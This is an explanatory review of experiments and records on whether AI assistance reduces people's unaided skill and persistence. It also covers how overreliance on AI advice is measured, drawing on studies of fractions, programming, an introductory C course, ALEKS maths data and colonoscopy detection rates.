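Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that an assistant that is always right can also leave people with lower scores. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 US adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes, 191 of them with an AI assistant and 163 without. The assistant used GPT-5 and already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same last three problems.

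On those three problems, people who had been given the assistant solved 57%, and people who had worked alone solved 74%. Participants could also skip problems, and the AI group skipped 20% while the other group skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty and everyone received the same payment.

These figures exclude people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. The researchers wanted to exclude anyone who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people could pass the practice problems with the AI's answers. As a result, the AI group lost only 6 of its 191 members, while the other group lost 43 of 163. If both groups started with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them stayed in the AI group. If none of those 44 could solve a single test problem, the rest of the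 AI group would have averaged about 75%, and the difference between the groups would vanish.

That is the worst case, and Liu and colleagues recognized the problem. For the second experiment they recruited 667 people and excluded those who failed three easy problems *before* the practice began, which removed similar shares of both groups. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost something from the screen. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the other group 77%. The difference is about a third of the original one, but still larger than chance would readily produce. The AI group again skipped problems more often (10% against 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

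The third experiment used reading comprehension questions and found larger effects. People who had practised with AI answered 76% of the test questions correctly, compared with 89% for people who had practised alone. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the other group skipped 1%, counting as skips any answers given too quickly for anyone to have read the text.

A skipped problem counts as wrong, so some of the lower scores reflect unwillingness rather than inability. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems it attempted and the other group about 83%, so skipping accounts for only part of the difference. An instructor marking an exam can't tell from a blank answer whether the student was unable to solve the problem or unwilling to try.

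Probably no one in the fraction experiments lost a skill. Fifteen minutes of disuse is too short for adults to forget what they learned at school. The people without AI had just done 11 or 12 problems by hand, while many of those with AI had not. One of the three test problems was also an exact repeat from the practice set. The AI users may only have needed a few problems to warm up. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect would last a few hours. A longer test, or a second one the next day, would help show whether the AI users had a slow start or a lasting loss of skill.

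### Programmers and a new library

Shen and Tamkin gave people who write code regularly 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They could all search the web, and half also had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The main experiment had 52 participants, 26 in each group. Other sample sizes cited for the study may come from its four pilots, which had 39, 107, 20 and 20 participants. Anthropic calls the 52 engineers mostly junior in its own account of the research, but more than half of them had been coding for at least seven years.

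The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a difference of 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI may have started slightly ahead by chance, since six of its members got full marks on a short preliminary quiz about this kind of programming, compared with three in the AI group. But people without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

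The largest difference was on the quiz questions about debugging. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical AI user ran into one. This fits the instructors' complaints about debugging and suggests that they arise because people learn to fix errors by making some. Experience did not remove the effect, so a company's experienced staff may also be at risk when their work requires something new. However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and the participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

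André Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), an experiment with 120 undergraduates, used a much longer delay. As Fan summarises it, students with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in traditional ways. Irritation at losing the chatbot could hardly last that long. Because the test was a surprise, neither group could make up for weak learning by revising. The test measured retained knowledge, which is not quite the same as a skill such as debugging.

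### A higher score after using AI

Knowledge can also improve with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 Middlebury College students 35 minutes in supervised computer labs to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as blockchain or gene editing, and write an essay on it. All could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website. A randomly chosen group could also use AI, and about two-thirds of that group did.

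On multiple-choice tests taken without AI, the group without AI access went from 31% correct before the session to 56% after it. Access to AI added another 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. (Contractor and Reyes reported 0.27 in the July version of their paper and revised it in October.) On an unannounced test about a week later, the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. If AI access made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that large about 7% of the time.

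The first test had five questions and the second had ten, so the advantage each time was about four-tenths of a question per student. A weakness of the first result is that students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the test, according to both their own reports and supervisors' observations. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules reduces the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, while excluding those whom supervisors caught reduces it only to 0.24. The second result is less certain statistically, but the researchers detected no rule-breaking in that session.

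The students also wrote a second essay that day, without AI. Human graders who didn't know which group each student was in, and an AI grader, rated the essays of students who had been given access to AI somewhat higher (by 0.24 standard deviations), though this too could plausibly be chance. There is no sign that one session with AI made them worse at writing about the topic.

Some earlier results fall between the extremes. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who learned programming with and without Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A day after training, those who had used Codex scored 61% when they wrote programs without it, and the others scored 63%. The comparison left out topics on which a learner had completed less than half of the training, so it provides little evidence about people who struggled.

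Contractor and Reyes combined the results of 14 other studies and found a small average gain in test scores, 0.19 standard deviations. By that measure, the negative findings are not typical of what happens when people get access to AI. But an average across different tools and tasks doesn't show how a particular tool will affect a particular skill, and the quality of the underlying research is uneven. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards of statistical power. Fan also cites a pooled analysis of mathematics teaching that found a benefit but also substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favorable results were more likely to be published. In 2026, a journal retracted a widely cited meta-analysis that had reported a positive effect.

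### Finished answers, hints and explanations

What people ask the AI for may explain much of the disagreement. In the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 61% of the students who used AI used it only to support their own work, for instance by having it explain a concept. Another 9% only had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both.

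A plausible mechanism is that learners practise the tested skill when they work out the next step themselves, and a finished answer removes that practice. A hint leaves most of it in place, and an explanation may even add to it if it clears up a confusion that would have stopped the learner.

Within each experiment, scores varied with how people used the AI. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users into six styles. The four people who had the assistant write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two people who had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Having the AI produce the answer may therefore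 do little harm if the person then studies it, but two people are too few to establish that.

In Contractor and Reyes's data, students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays with it than the group without access. A week later, their unassisted essays were no better than that group's, and they scored 0.24 standard deviations lower on the test that day. But if about half of the 211 students had access, only six or seven had AI do the work, and the difference on the test could easily be chance.

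Participants chose these styles themselves. Those who ask for hints may be more curious or more able, and they might have done better even without AI. The fraction experiment provides good evidence that such differences matter. Of the people who had the assistant, 12% said they never used it, and they solved 89% of the test problems. The group that had no assistant solved 77%. Neither set of people had help from AI, so AI can't explain the gap. The people who didn't use the assistant were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with. The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy problems, too few to reveal much about either quality.

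Experiments that assign the *type* of help are more convincing. In the Turkish school, for example, pupils given the guided tutor scored about five marks higher on the exam than those given the open chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI. In four of them, learners steered towards working with the AI scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher afterwards. In another, learners gained no more knowledge from a tutor with built-in guidance than from ordinary ChatGPT.

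The sixth, by Franco and colleagues (2026), is the most troublesome for the explanation. Written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't rise, even though pasting questions is supposedly what does the harm. Perhaps the students changed their habits too little to affect their scores. It's also possible that mainly weaker students paste questions, and that stopping them doesn't make them stronger.

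Even when researchers assign the tool at random, some doubt remains about what made the difference. Bastani and colleagues' tutor gave hints, but its instructions also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which the open chatbot lacked. Fan points out that researchers assign an interface, not how the learner thinks while using it. A student can click through hints without thinking or check a finished answer line by line.

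The split may also depend on whether the AI did the task that the test measured. The Turkish pupils let a chatbot solve maths problems and were then tested on solving similar problems themselves. Contractor and Reyes's students used AI to help with their writing, but the multiple-choice tests covered their knowledge of blockchain or gene editing. Access to AI shifted about 5% of their time away from writing, mostly to reading and searching, which are probably better preparation for such a test. If so, a student who has AI tidy up a lab report could learn more chemistry but get less practice at writing reports. Barcaui's result is a reason for caution, because his students also took a test of knowledge and did worse after using a chatbot.

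### Missed skill formation or de-skilling

Most of these experiments studied people who were learning something, so they can show only missed skill formation. Even the experienced programmers were new to Trio, so a low score on the Trio quiz doesn't show whether their general programming skills had deteriorated.

The exposure was also brief, lasting 35 minutes in two of the experiments and about 15 minutes in the ones with fractions. The Turkish school's four sessions over a semester are closer to real use, but still far from the daily use of someone who has worked with AI for two years. Over longer periods, the effects could accumulate, or people could learn from a few bad experiences when to do the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which write and run code with less human involvement, but they tested only a chat assistant.

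Transfer tests are rare too. In an experiment with 117 participants, Fan and colleagues (2025), as summarised by a different Fan, found that ChatGPT raised essay scores without a detectable difference in knowledge gained or in transfer. This offers little reassurance because the participants had not spent months using ChatGPT.

To demonstrate de-skilling, researchers would have to start with people who already have a skill, measure it, and give AI to a random half of them for long enough that the other half gets noticeably more practice. They would then test both halves without AI. This is hard to arrange because few employers would deny half their staff a useful tool for a year, and many of those denied it would use it anyway. The fall in detection rates among experienced colonoscopists concerns an existing skill, but the evidence comes from clinic records, not from such an experiment.

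None of the experiments described here measured how fast people recovered after losing the AI. A supervisor who works alongside someone for the following month might be better able to see that than a researcher who tests them once.

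## Experiments that give the person wrong AI advice

To measure overreliance, researchers let people use an AI, make some of its advice wrong, and see whether they notice. A test without AI shows only what people can do alone. Two doctors may get the same score on such a test even if one usually checks an AI's suggestions and the other accepts them all.

### The standard procedure

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions, each about a short passage. Participants first chose one of four answers without the AI's help. They then saw the question again with the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In each batch of six questions, the researchers set the AI to be right on four and wrong on two.

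Psychologists had long used this arrangement to study how people take advice from other people. The first answer is essential because without it, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, nobody can tell how the person would have decided alone.

Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong, because they would have almost nothing to observe if it made only one mistake in a hundred. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that identified fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they selected 16 reviews so that it was wrong about half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. People who have seen an AI be right for months may check it less than participants who have just started using it, so the results may not carry over to everyday use.

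He and colleagues calculated several measures from the two answers, including these four:

- **Agreement fraction:** the share of all final answers that match the AI's.
- **Switch fraction:** of the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share the person corrected.
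- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The agreement fraction is the simplest measure, but a student who would have given the same ten answers as the AI anyway scores 100% without being influenced. The switch fraction avoids this problem but counts changes for the better and for the worse alike. Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR to separate the two. Only a person who can tell good advice from bad will score high on both. Someone who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who never changes an answer has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

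Either number can be misleading by itself. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with 200 people, those who received advice without explanations had an RSR of 72% and a RAIR of 30%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people seem to have stuck with their first answers whether or not those were correct. Each review was either fake or genuine, so a RAIR of 30% means that they kept a wrong first answer 70% of the time, almost as often as they kept a right one. They may have had little basis for judging the AI's advice, since their first answers were right only 55.5% of the time and guessing would have achieved 50%.

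Results also depend on how the AI presents its advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% and RSR hardly changed. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds with the help of an AI. RSR was 89% when the AI gave no explanation and 73% when it showed similar pictures with the important features marked. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A company can't assume that a rate from one of these experiments applies to its own users.

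### When skill falls and self-reliance does not

Comparing answers given before and after the AI's advice can also show that a person's skill has declined while their overreliance, measured as the share of correct answers they abandon for wrong advice, has stayed the same. Suppose someone uses an AI for yes-or-no questions, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. The user first answers 12 of the 20 correctly, then keeps 6 of those 12 answers after seeing the AI's advice. Months later, on 20 equally hard questions where the AI is again wrong, the user first answers 8 correctly and keeps 4.

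| | Right at first | Right answers kept | RSR | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 of 20 | 6 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Months later | 8 of 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 16 |

The calculation assumes that when the user and the AI are both wrong, the user doesn't change the answer. The share of questions the user gets right despite wrong advice is then first-answer accuracy multiplied by RSR. That share falls from 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 at the start to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 later because the user has lost skill and gives fewer right first answers. RSR, the measure of self-reliance, stays at 0.5 because the user is as willing as before to keep a right answer.

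The user could also give the same 16 wrong answers without losing any skill. If they still got 12 right at first but kept only 4, RSR would drop from 0.5 to 0.33. A supervisor would want to know which had happened, because someone who has lost the skill needs practice, while someone who gives up right answers too easily needs to question the AI more.

The procedure collects the evidence needed to tell, because the first answers serve as a short test without AI and the drop from 12 to 8 is a change from baseline. A separate removal test would still be useful, since people who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer.

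Real data would be noisier than this example. With only 8 right first answers, a user who keeps half of them in the long run would score from 0.25 to 0.75 about 93% of the time. RSR also becomes less precise as skill falls, because it uses fewer cases. Researchers would need far more than 20 wrong suggestions to say much about one person.

Casolin and colleagues show that a pooled RSR mostly reflects the habits of the most able people, because those who get more first answers right contribute more cases. They therefore calculate a score for each person and average the scores. They give people with no eligible cases a score of 50%, which makes someone who never had a right answer to defend look the same as someone who gave up half of their right answers.

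### A review of reliance measures

Researchers disagree on which cases count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and selected 22 from 729 search results. Twenty had people answer both before and after seeing the advice. Ten of the 22 measured reliance using only the advice and the final answer, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view. Another ten used RAIR and RSR, and two measured how strongly the AI pulls people towards better or worse decisions. The table shows how the two common approaches treat cases in which the AI is wrong.

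| First answer | Final answer | Traditional view | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Counts as kept |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Counts as given up |
| Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out |

The user in the example became more overreliant by the traditional count, accepting 16 wrong suggestions instead of 14, but their RSR did not change. The traditional count is closer to the ordinary meaning of overreliance. However, it rises whenever people's own skill falls, so a researcher who reports only that count could mistake de-skilling for growing carelessness.

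Many of the 22 studies also asked participants how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such answers do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately. For example, a user may trust an AI highly just because it tends to agree with them.

Stated attitudes are still somewhat useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Shaw and Nave found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that participants who trusted AI more also deferred to it more. A survey could therefore help a company guess which users follow its chatbot most, but it would not show whether those users stop following the chatbot when it is wrong.

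There is also little evidence about the users such a company would care about. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people, mostly through paid online platforms, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Raees and Papangelis add that most research covers one-off interactions, that few studies examine generative AI, and that researchers rarely measure de-skilling. Existing studies mostly lack the second half of the 20-case example, in which someone tests the same user again months later.

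### Deliberately faulty code in a programming course

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the ordinary coursework of an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Of the 1,037 enrolled students, 917 attempted at least one of five short tasks, such as counting the negative numbers in a list. Students had a week to do the graded assignment at home and received credit for solving two tasks.

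For each task, the student described the program in plain language and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote it. The system then ran the code against hidden tests. If the code failed, the student saw it unchanged, along with the failed tests. If the code passed, the system had the same model insert a bug, checked that the broken version ran but failed the tests, and showed the student that version. One planted bug made a counter go up by two for each negative number. About 7% of the AI's responses reached students as correct code because the system could not produce a usable bug.

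Students could then edit the code themselves or send the AI a new prompt. Since the system broke nearly every correct program, they usually had to fix some of the code by hand to finish a task. Pădurean and colleagues analysed 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task, with 6,071 responses to faulty code. The table covers only sessions in which the AI's first reply contained a bug, and shows what students did next.

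| | Planted bug | AI's own bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code by hand | 67.6% | 45.4% |
| Sent a new prompt | 31.5% | 51.7% |
| Succeeded at this step | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Succeeded, among those who edited by hand | 92.2% | 63.3% |

Students who sent a new prompt counted as successful if the AI's next program would have passed the tests before the system broke it. The success rate among students who edited by hand is a better measure of their own ability.

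Students repaired planted bugs more often than the AI's own, largely because the planted bugs were small faults in programs that had just worked. The typical edit, successful or not, changed 4 characters for a planted bug and 24 for one of the AI's own. The AI's own bugs often came from a misunderstanding of the task, which a student might need to resolve by describing the task better. Pădurean and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as evidence that a bug's source causes students to do better or worse.

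The 92% success rate is limited evidence against instructors' complaints that students can't debug AI-generated code. The course had warned students that the AI was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The failed tests then showed them that something was wrong, so they had to repair the error but didn't have to notice it themselves. They also worked at home, so some may have asked another chatbot to find the bug.

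For the same reason, the study doesn't measure overreliance. Students had no chance to submit the broken program without knowing it was broken, so the study can't show which students would have done so. They also didn't write their own version first, so nobody can calculate RSR. The study had no comparison group or later test without AI that could show whether the practice improved their debugging.

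A small change to the design would bring it much closer to measuring overreliance. The system could withhold the test results until students submit their work, and researchers could count how many submit a planted bug. Afterwards, the same students could try to fix similar bugs under supervision, knowing that the programs are faulty. Students who can fix a bug when told about it but submitted a similar one unchecked probably relied too much on the AI. Those who still can't fix it more likely submitted the planted bug because they lack the skill.

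### Chatbots and questions without one right answer

Tests could show whether a program written for the Auckland tasks was correct, but much of what people ask chatbots for can't be checked this way. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter or a career change usually has no first answer, and no single correct letter exists to compare the result with. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measures such as the switch fraction do not work for such requests. Advice arrives over many turns, parts may be good and others bad, and a person can accept the chatbot's argument while rejecting its recommendation.

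Researchers could ask people to write down an answer before they open the chatbot, but this would change the behaviour they want to observe. He et al. cite earlier work in which making people decide before seeing the AI's advice reduced overreliance. If that holds generally, the standard procedure shows less overreliance than there is in ordinary use, where most people ask the AI before thinking about the question themselves.

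Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the AI's text the user keeps in the final version, and how this changes over a conversation. The comparison is easy to automate, but it doesn't separate overreliance from sensible reliance, such as a lawyer keeping 95% of an excellent draft. They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that overreliance means relying on the AI and not achieving the desired result. This works even when there is no correct answer, but it counts a job applicant as overreliant for following good advice and losing to a stronger candidate.

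Their suggestion to record how people check the AI, for example by opening its sources or asking follow-up questions, seems more promising. Researchers can record checking as it happens, regardless of how things turn out. Still, an expert may spot a mistake without opening anything, so researchers would need to compare records of checking with what happens when the AI is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled studies with planted errors for this purpose.

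Shaw and Nave's experiments are closer to ordinary chatbot use than most. Participants solved problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to have an obvious but wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty answers (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In an experiment with 359 people, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants who consulted the chatbot followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

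Those figures suggest that people adjusted only slightly to whether the chatbot was right. But the 79.8% combines people whom the chatbot misled with people who would have fallen for the obvious answer anyway. Researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect without asking for first answers by randomly assigning other people to work alone. If 60% of people solve a problem alone and only 30% solve it when a chatbot offers a wrong answer, the wrong answer lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points. This comparison doesn't give an RSR for any individual, but it does measure the average harm from the advice.

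For longer pieces of work, researchers could plant one easily verified error, such as a wrong date in an otherwise sound report, and check whether it remains in the final version. This method would not work for questions of judgment, such as whether to leave a job, because nobody could be certain which advice was wrong.

### What an instructor can see

An instructor who marks homework usually sees only the final answer. If it's wrong, the student may have had the right answer and changed it because of a chatbot, or may never have known it and accepted the chatbot's mistake. The student may also have ignored correct advice or not used AI at all. Only students who gave up a right answer lower the class's RSR, and the instructor can't identify them from the finished homework.

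Such cases may also be rare. Suppose students consult an AI on 300 homework questions and it gives wrong advice on 5% of them, or 15. If the students would have answered 60% of those 15 correctly alone, they could give up a right answer on only 9. The instructor would have to recognise those 9 among the 300 without knowing what the AI had said. Only obvious fabrications, such as invented references, would stand out.

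Instructors can learn more if they collect students' first attempts. They could even run the standard procedure in class. Thirty students would answer ten questions on paper, look at an AI's answers, four of them wrong, and then answer again in a different colour. That would produce 120 cases of wrong advice. If 60% of the first answers to those four questions were right, the instructor could calculate the class's RSR from 72 cases. All 300 first answers would also show what the students can do without AI.

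## Records from classrooms, clinics and AI services

Most experiments that test people without AI follow them for an hour or less. Learning platforms, hospitals and contest websites keep records for years, and some include work that people did where they couldn't use AI. These records can show how unassisted performance changes while people use AI in ordinary life. They are harder to interpret than experiments because AI use was usually not assigned at random and often not recorded.

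### Word problems and graph problems on ALEKS

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths learning platform used by more than four million students a year. The records show how long students spent on a topic but not whether they were using a chatbot, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. A word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, is entirely text, so a student can paste it into ChatGPT and copy back the answer within seconds. For a graph problem, the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen, which can't be done by pasting text.

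If students use chatbots to avoid the work, the time they spend on word problems should fall relative to the time they spend on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Suppose word problems used to take 10 minutes and graph problems 8. If the times fall to 7.5 and 6 minutes, both have dropped by a quarter, and the cause is probably something that affects all of maths. If word problems fall to 7.5 minutes but graph problems still take 8, the cause is something specific to word problems.

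Rismanchian and colleagues made this comparison with 3.2 million records of students learning topics between 2015 and 2025. Their model adjusts for how long each topic usually takes and for any change that affected all topics in a given quarter. The table shows the estimated change in time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, by the eleventh quarter after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in relative time | 95% confidence interval |
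|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The model assumes that the decline grew steadily, so the 26.9% for college students is the estimated decline at the end of the period. A version that instead estimates a single shift for the whole period after the release gives an average fall of 10.0%. The differences between age groups are consistent with students using chatbots, since ten-year-olds have less freedom than college students to use them unsupervised.

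Beforehand, college students had been getting slower at word problems, relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Adjusting for this trend, which ran in the opposite direction to the later drop, increases the drop to 35.8%. But Rismanchian and colleagues point out that the earlier changes look partly cyclical, so the trend might not have continued.

### Supervised and unsupervised tests

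Students might have spent less time on each problem without learning less, because they had become better at word problems or found explanations that got them to the answer sooner. To check, Rismanchian and colleagues used a second set of records, from a placement test that more than 400 US colleges use to decide which maths course a new student may take. Some students take the test under supervision at a testing centre, and others take it remotely and unsupervised.

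Over the eleven quarters, the time students took to answer word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems on the unsupervised tests but did not change on the supervised tests, with a margin of error of about 3% in either direction. Students who had become quicker at word problems should have been quicker on the supervised tests too. However, this comparison covers only time spent answering test questions, and the larger fall of 26.9% was in study time, which had no supervised version to compare.

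The researchers then checked whether students' answers were correct. The placement test chooses most of its questions according to how the student is doing, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. But about one question in 30 is an extra one that the system assigns at random. On supervised tests, students gave 6,698 answers to these extra questions between 2020 and 2025. By the eleventh quarter after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. On unsupervised tests, with 3,223 answers, the odds had risen by 85%.

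Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 25% fall in odds means a smaller percentage fall in correct answers. If 80% of students answer a question correctly, the odds are 4 to 1. Cutting them by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% correct. For the share of correct answers to fall by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, the odds would have to drop by more than 60%. From the same 80% starting point, the rise on unsupervised tests would bring students to about 88% correct.

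A college that looked only at its unsupervised results would therefore conclude that students were getting better at word problems, while its supervised results suggested they were getting worse. Instructors describe a similar pattern when they complain of excellent homework followed by failed exams.

### What the ALEKS comparison can and cannot rule out

Many other explanations can be ruled out because they would have affected scores on both kinds of problem or both kinds of test. If new students were simply weaker at maths, they should have done worse on graph problems too. If ALEKS had made its word problems easier, scores on them should also have risen at the testing centre. ALEKS also added no AI tutor or new hints during the period. Students did better on word problems only when unsupervised, which is hard to explain unless many of them were getting help, most likely from chatbots.

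The fall on supervised tests needs a different explanation, because students could not use AI during those tests. Rismanchian and colleagues attribute it to AI use during earlier study, which left students with less practice. They argue that no other single mechanism predicts results that move in opposite directions, but two mechanisms together could. Suppose students who missed school during the pandemic read less well, and therefore struggle more with word problems than with graphs. Their scores on word problems would fall at the testing centre, while at home a chatbot would hide the weakness. The records would then look the same even if using AI to study had done no harm.

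The researchers found that their results hold without the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021. Leaving those out removes the answers students gave during the worst disruption, but it keeps students who were in middle school then and reached college later. A stronger check would compare students with similar schooling but different amounts of AI use, but the records contain no measure of individual use.

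The data also don't follow the same students from study to test. The study times come from courses on ALEKS, and the test results come from people taking the placement test, many of whom may never have taken those courses. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that a particular student used AI to study and later failed a question on the same material. Supervision also was not assigned at random, and colleges that insist on it may attract different students. This would matter only if the difference between the two groups of students changed over time and affected word problems in particular.

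The result on supervised tests is also the least certain statistically. The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The researchers also shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random 1,000 times, and in 5.6% of the shuffles the result was at least as large as the real one. When they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty, the figure was 2.7%. The fall in study time passed the same checks easily, so the evidence that students changed how they study is much stronger than the evidence that they learned less.

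Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth had been an intern there. Their access made the study possible, but it would be good for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The method may not work for much longer. Rismanchian and colleagues note that AI systems can increasingly read images and control a web browser, so students will be able to hand over graph problems as well. If students hand over both kinds of problem, the gap between the two will shrink even as they do less of the work.

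If the researchers are right about the cause, they found missed skill formation, since most students taking a placement test are still learning the maths it covers. Graph problems stand in for a comparison group of students without AI. An observer who knows how a class did on different kinds of task could make a similar comparison if some of those tasks are still hard to give to a chatbot.

### Colonoscopies without AI in Poland

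The best-known evidence that *experienced* people lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, where the AI is an image-recognition system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It works very differently from a chatbot. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

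Once they had the AI, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

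The study measured the fall in detection by comparing the periods before and after the AI was introduced, and nobody randomised which doctors or clinics would get it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, correctly describes this comparison as non-randomised. Some accounts call the study randomised, which is an understandable mistake because the centres belonged to a larger trial in which the date decided whether the AI was on. A comparison between days with and without AI *after* its introduction is therefore close to a randomised one.

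Much else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or short of time.

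The patients also differed. Those examined without AI in the second period were somewhat younger (median age 59 instead of 62), which would lower the detection rate because adenomas are much more common in older people. They also included more men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60. However, they could not adjust for every way in which patients on a waiting list differ from others, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

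Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies done with AI, a higher rate than on days without AI but lower than the 28.4% the same group had found before they had any AI. If only their unaided performance had declined, one might expect AI to make up the loss, since an analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such systems raise detection by about eight percentage points. The lower rate could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had become less attentive whether or not they were using AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

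The most serious findings did not show a similar fall. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed at about 0.06, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Both are rare enough that a real decline could have gone unnoticed.

Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. A doctor used to waiting for the machine to mark a growth may do badly on a day without it, yet search as well as ever when reminded to. The result for a patient examined that day is the same whether the doctor has lost the skill or only changed habits, but a reminder would correct only the habit.

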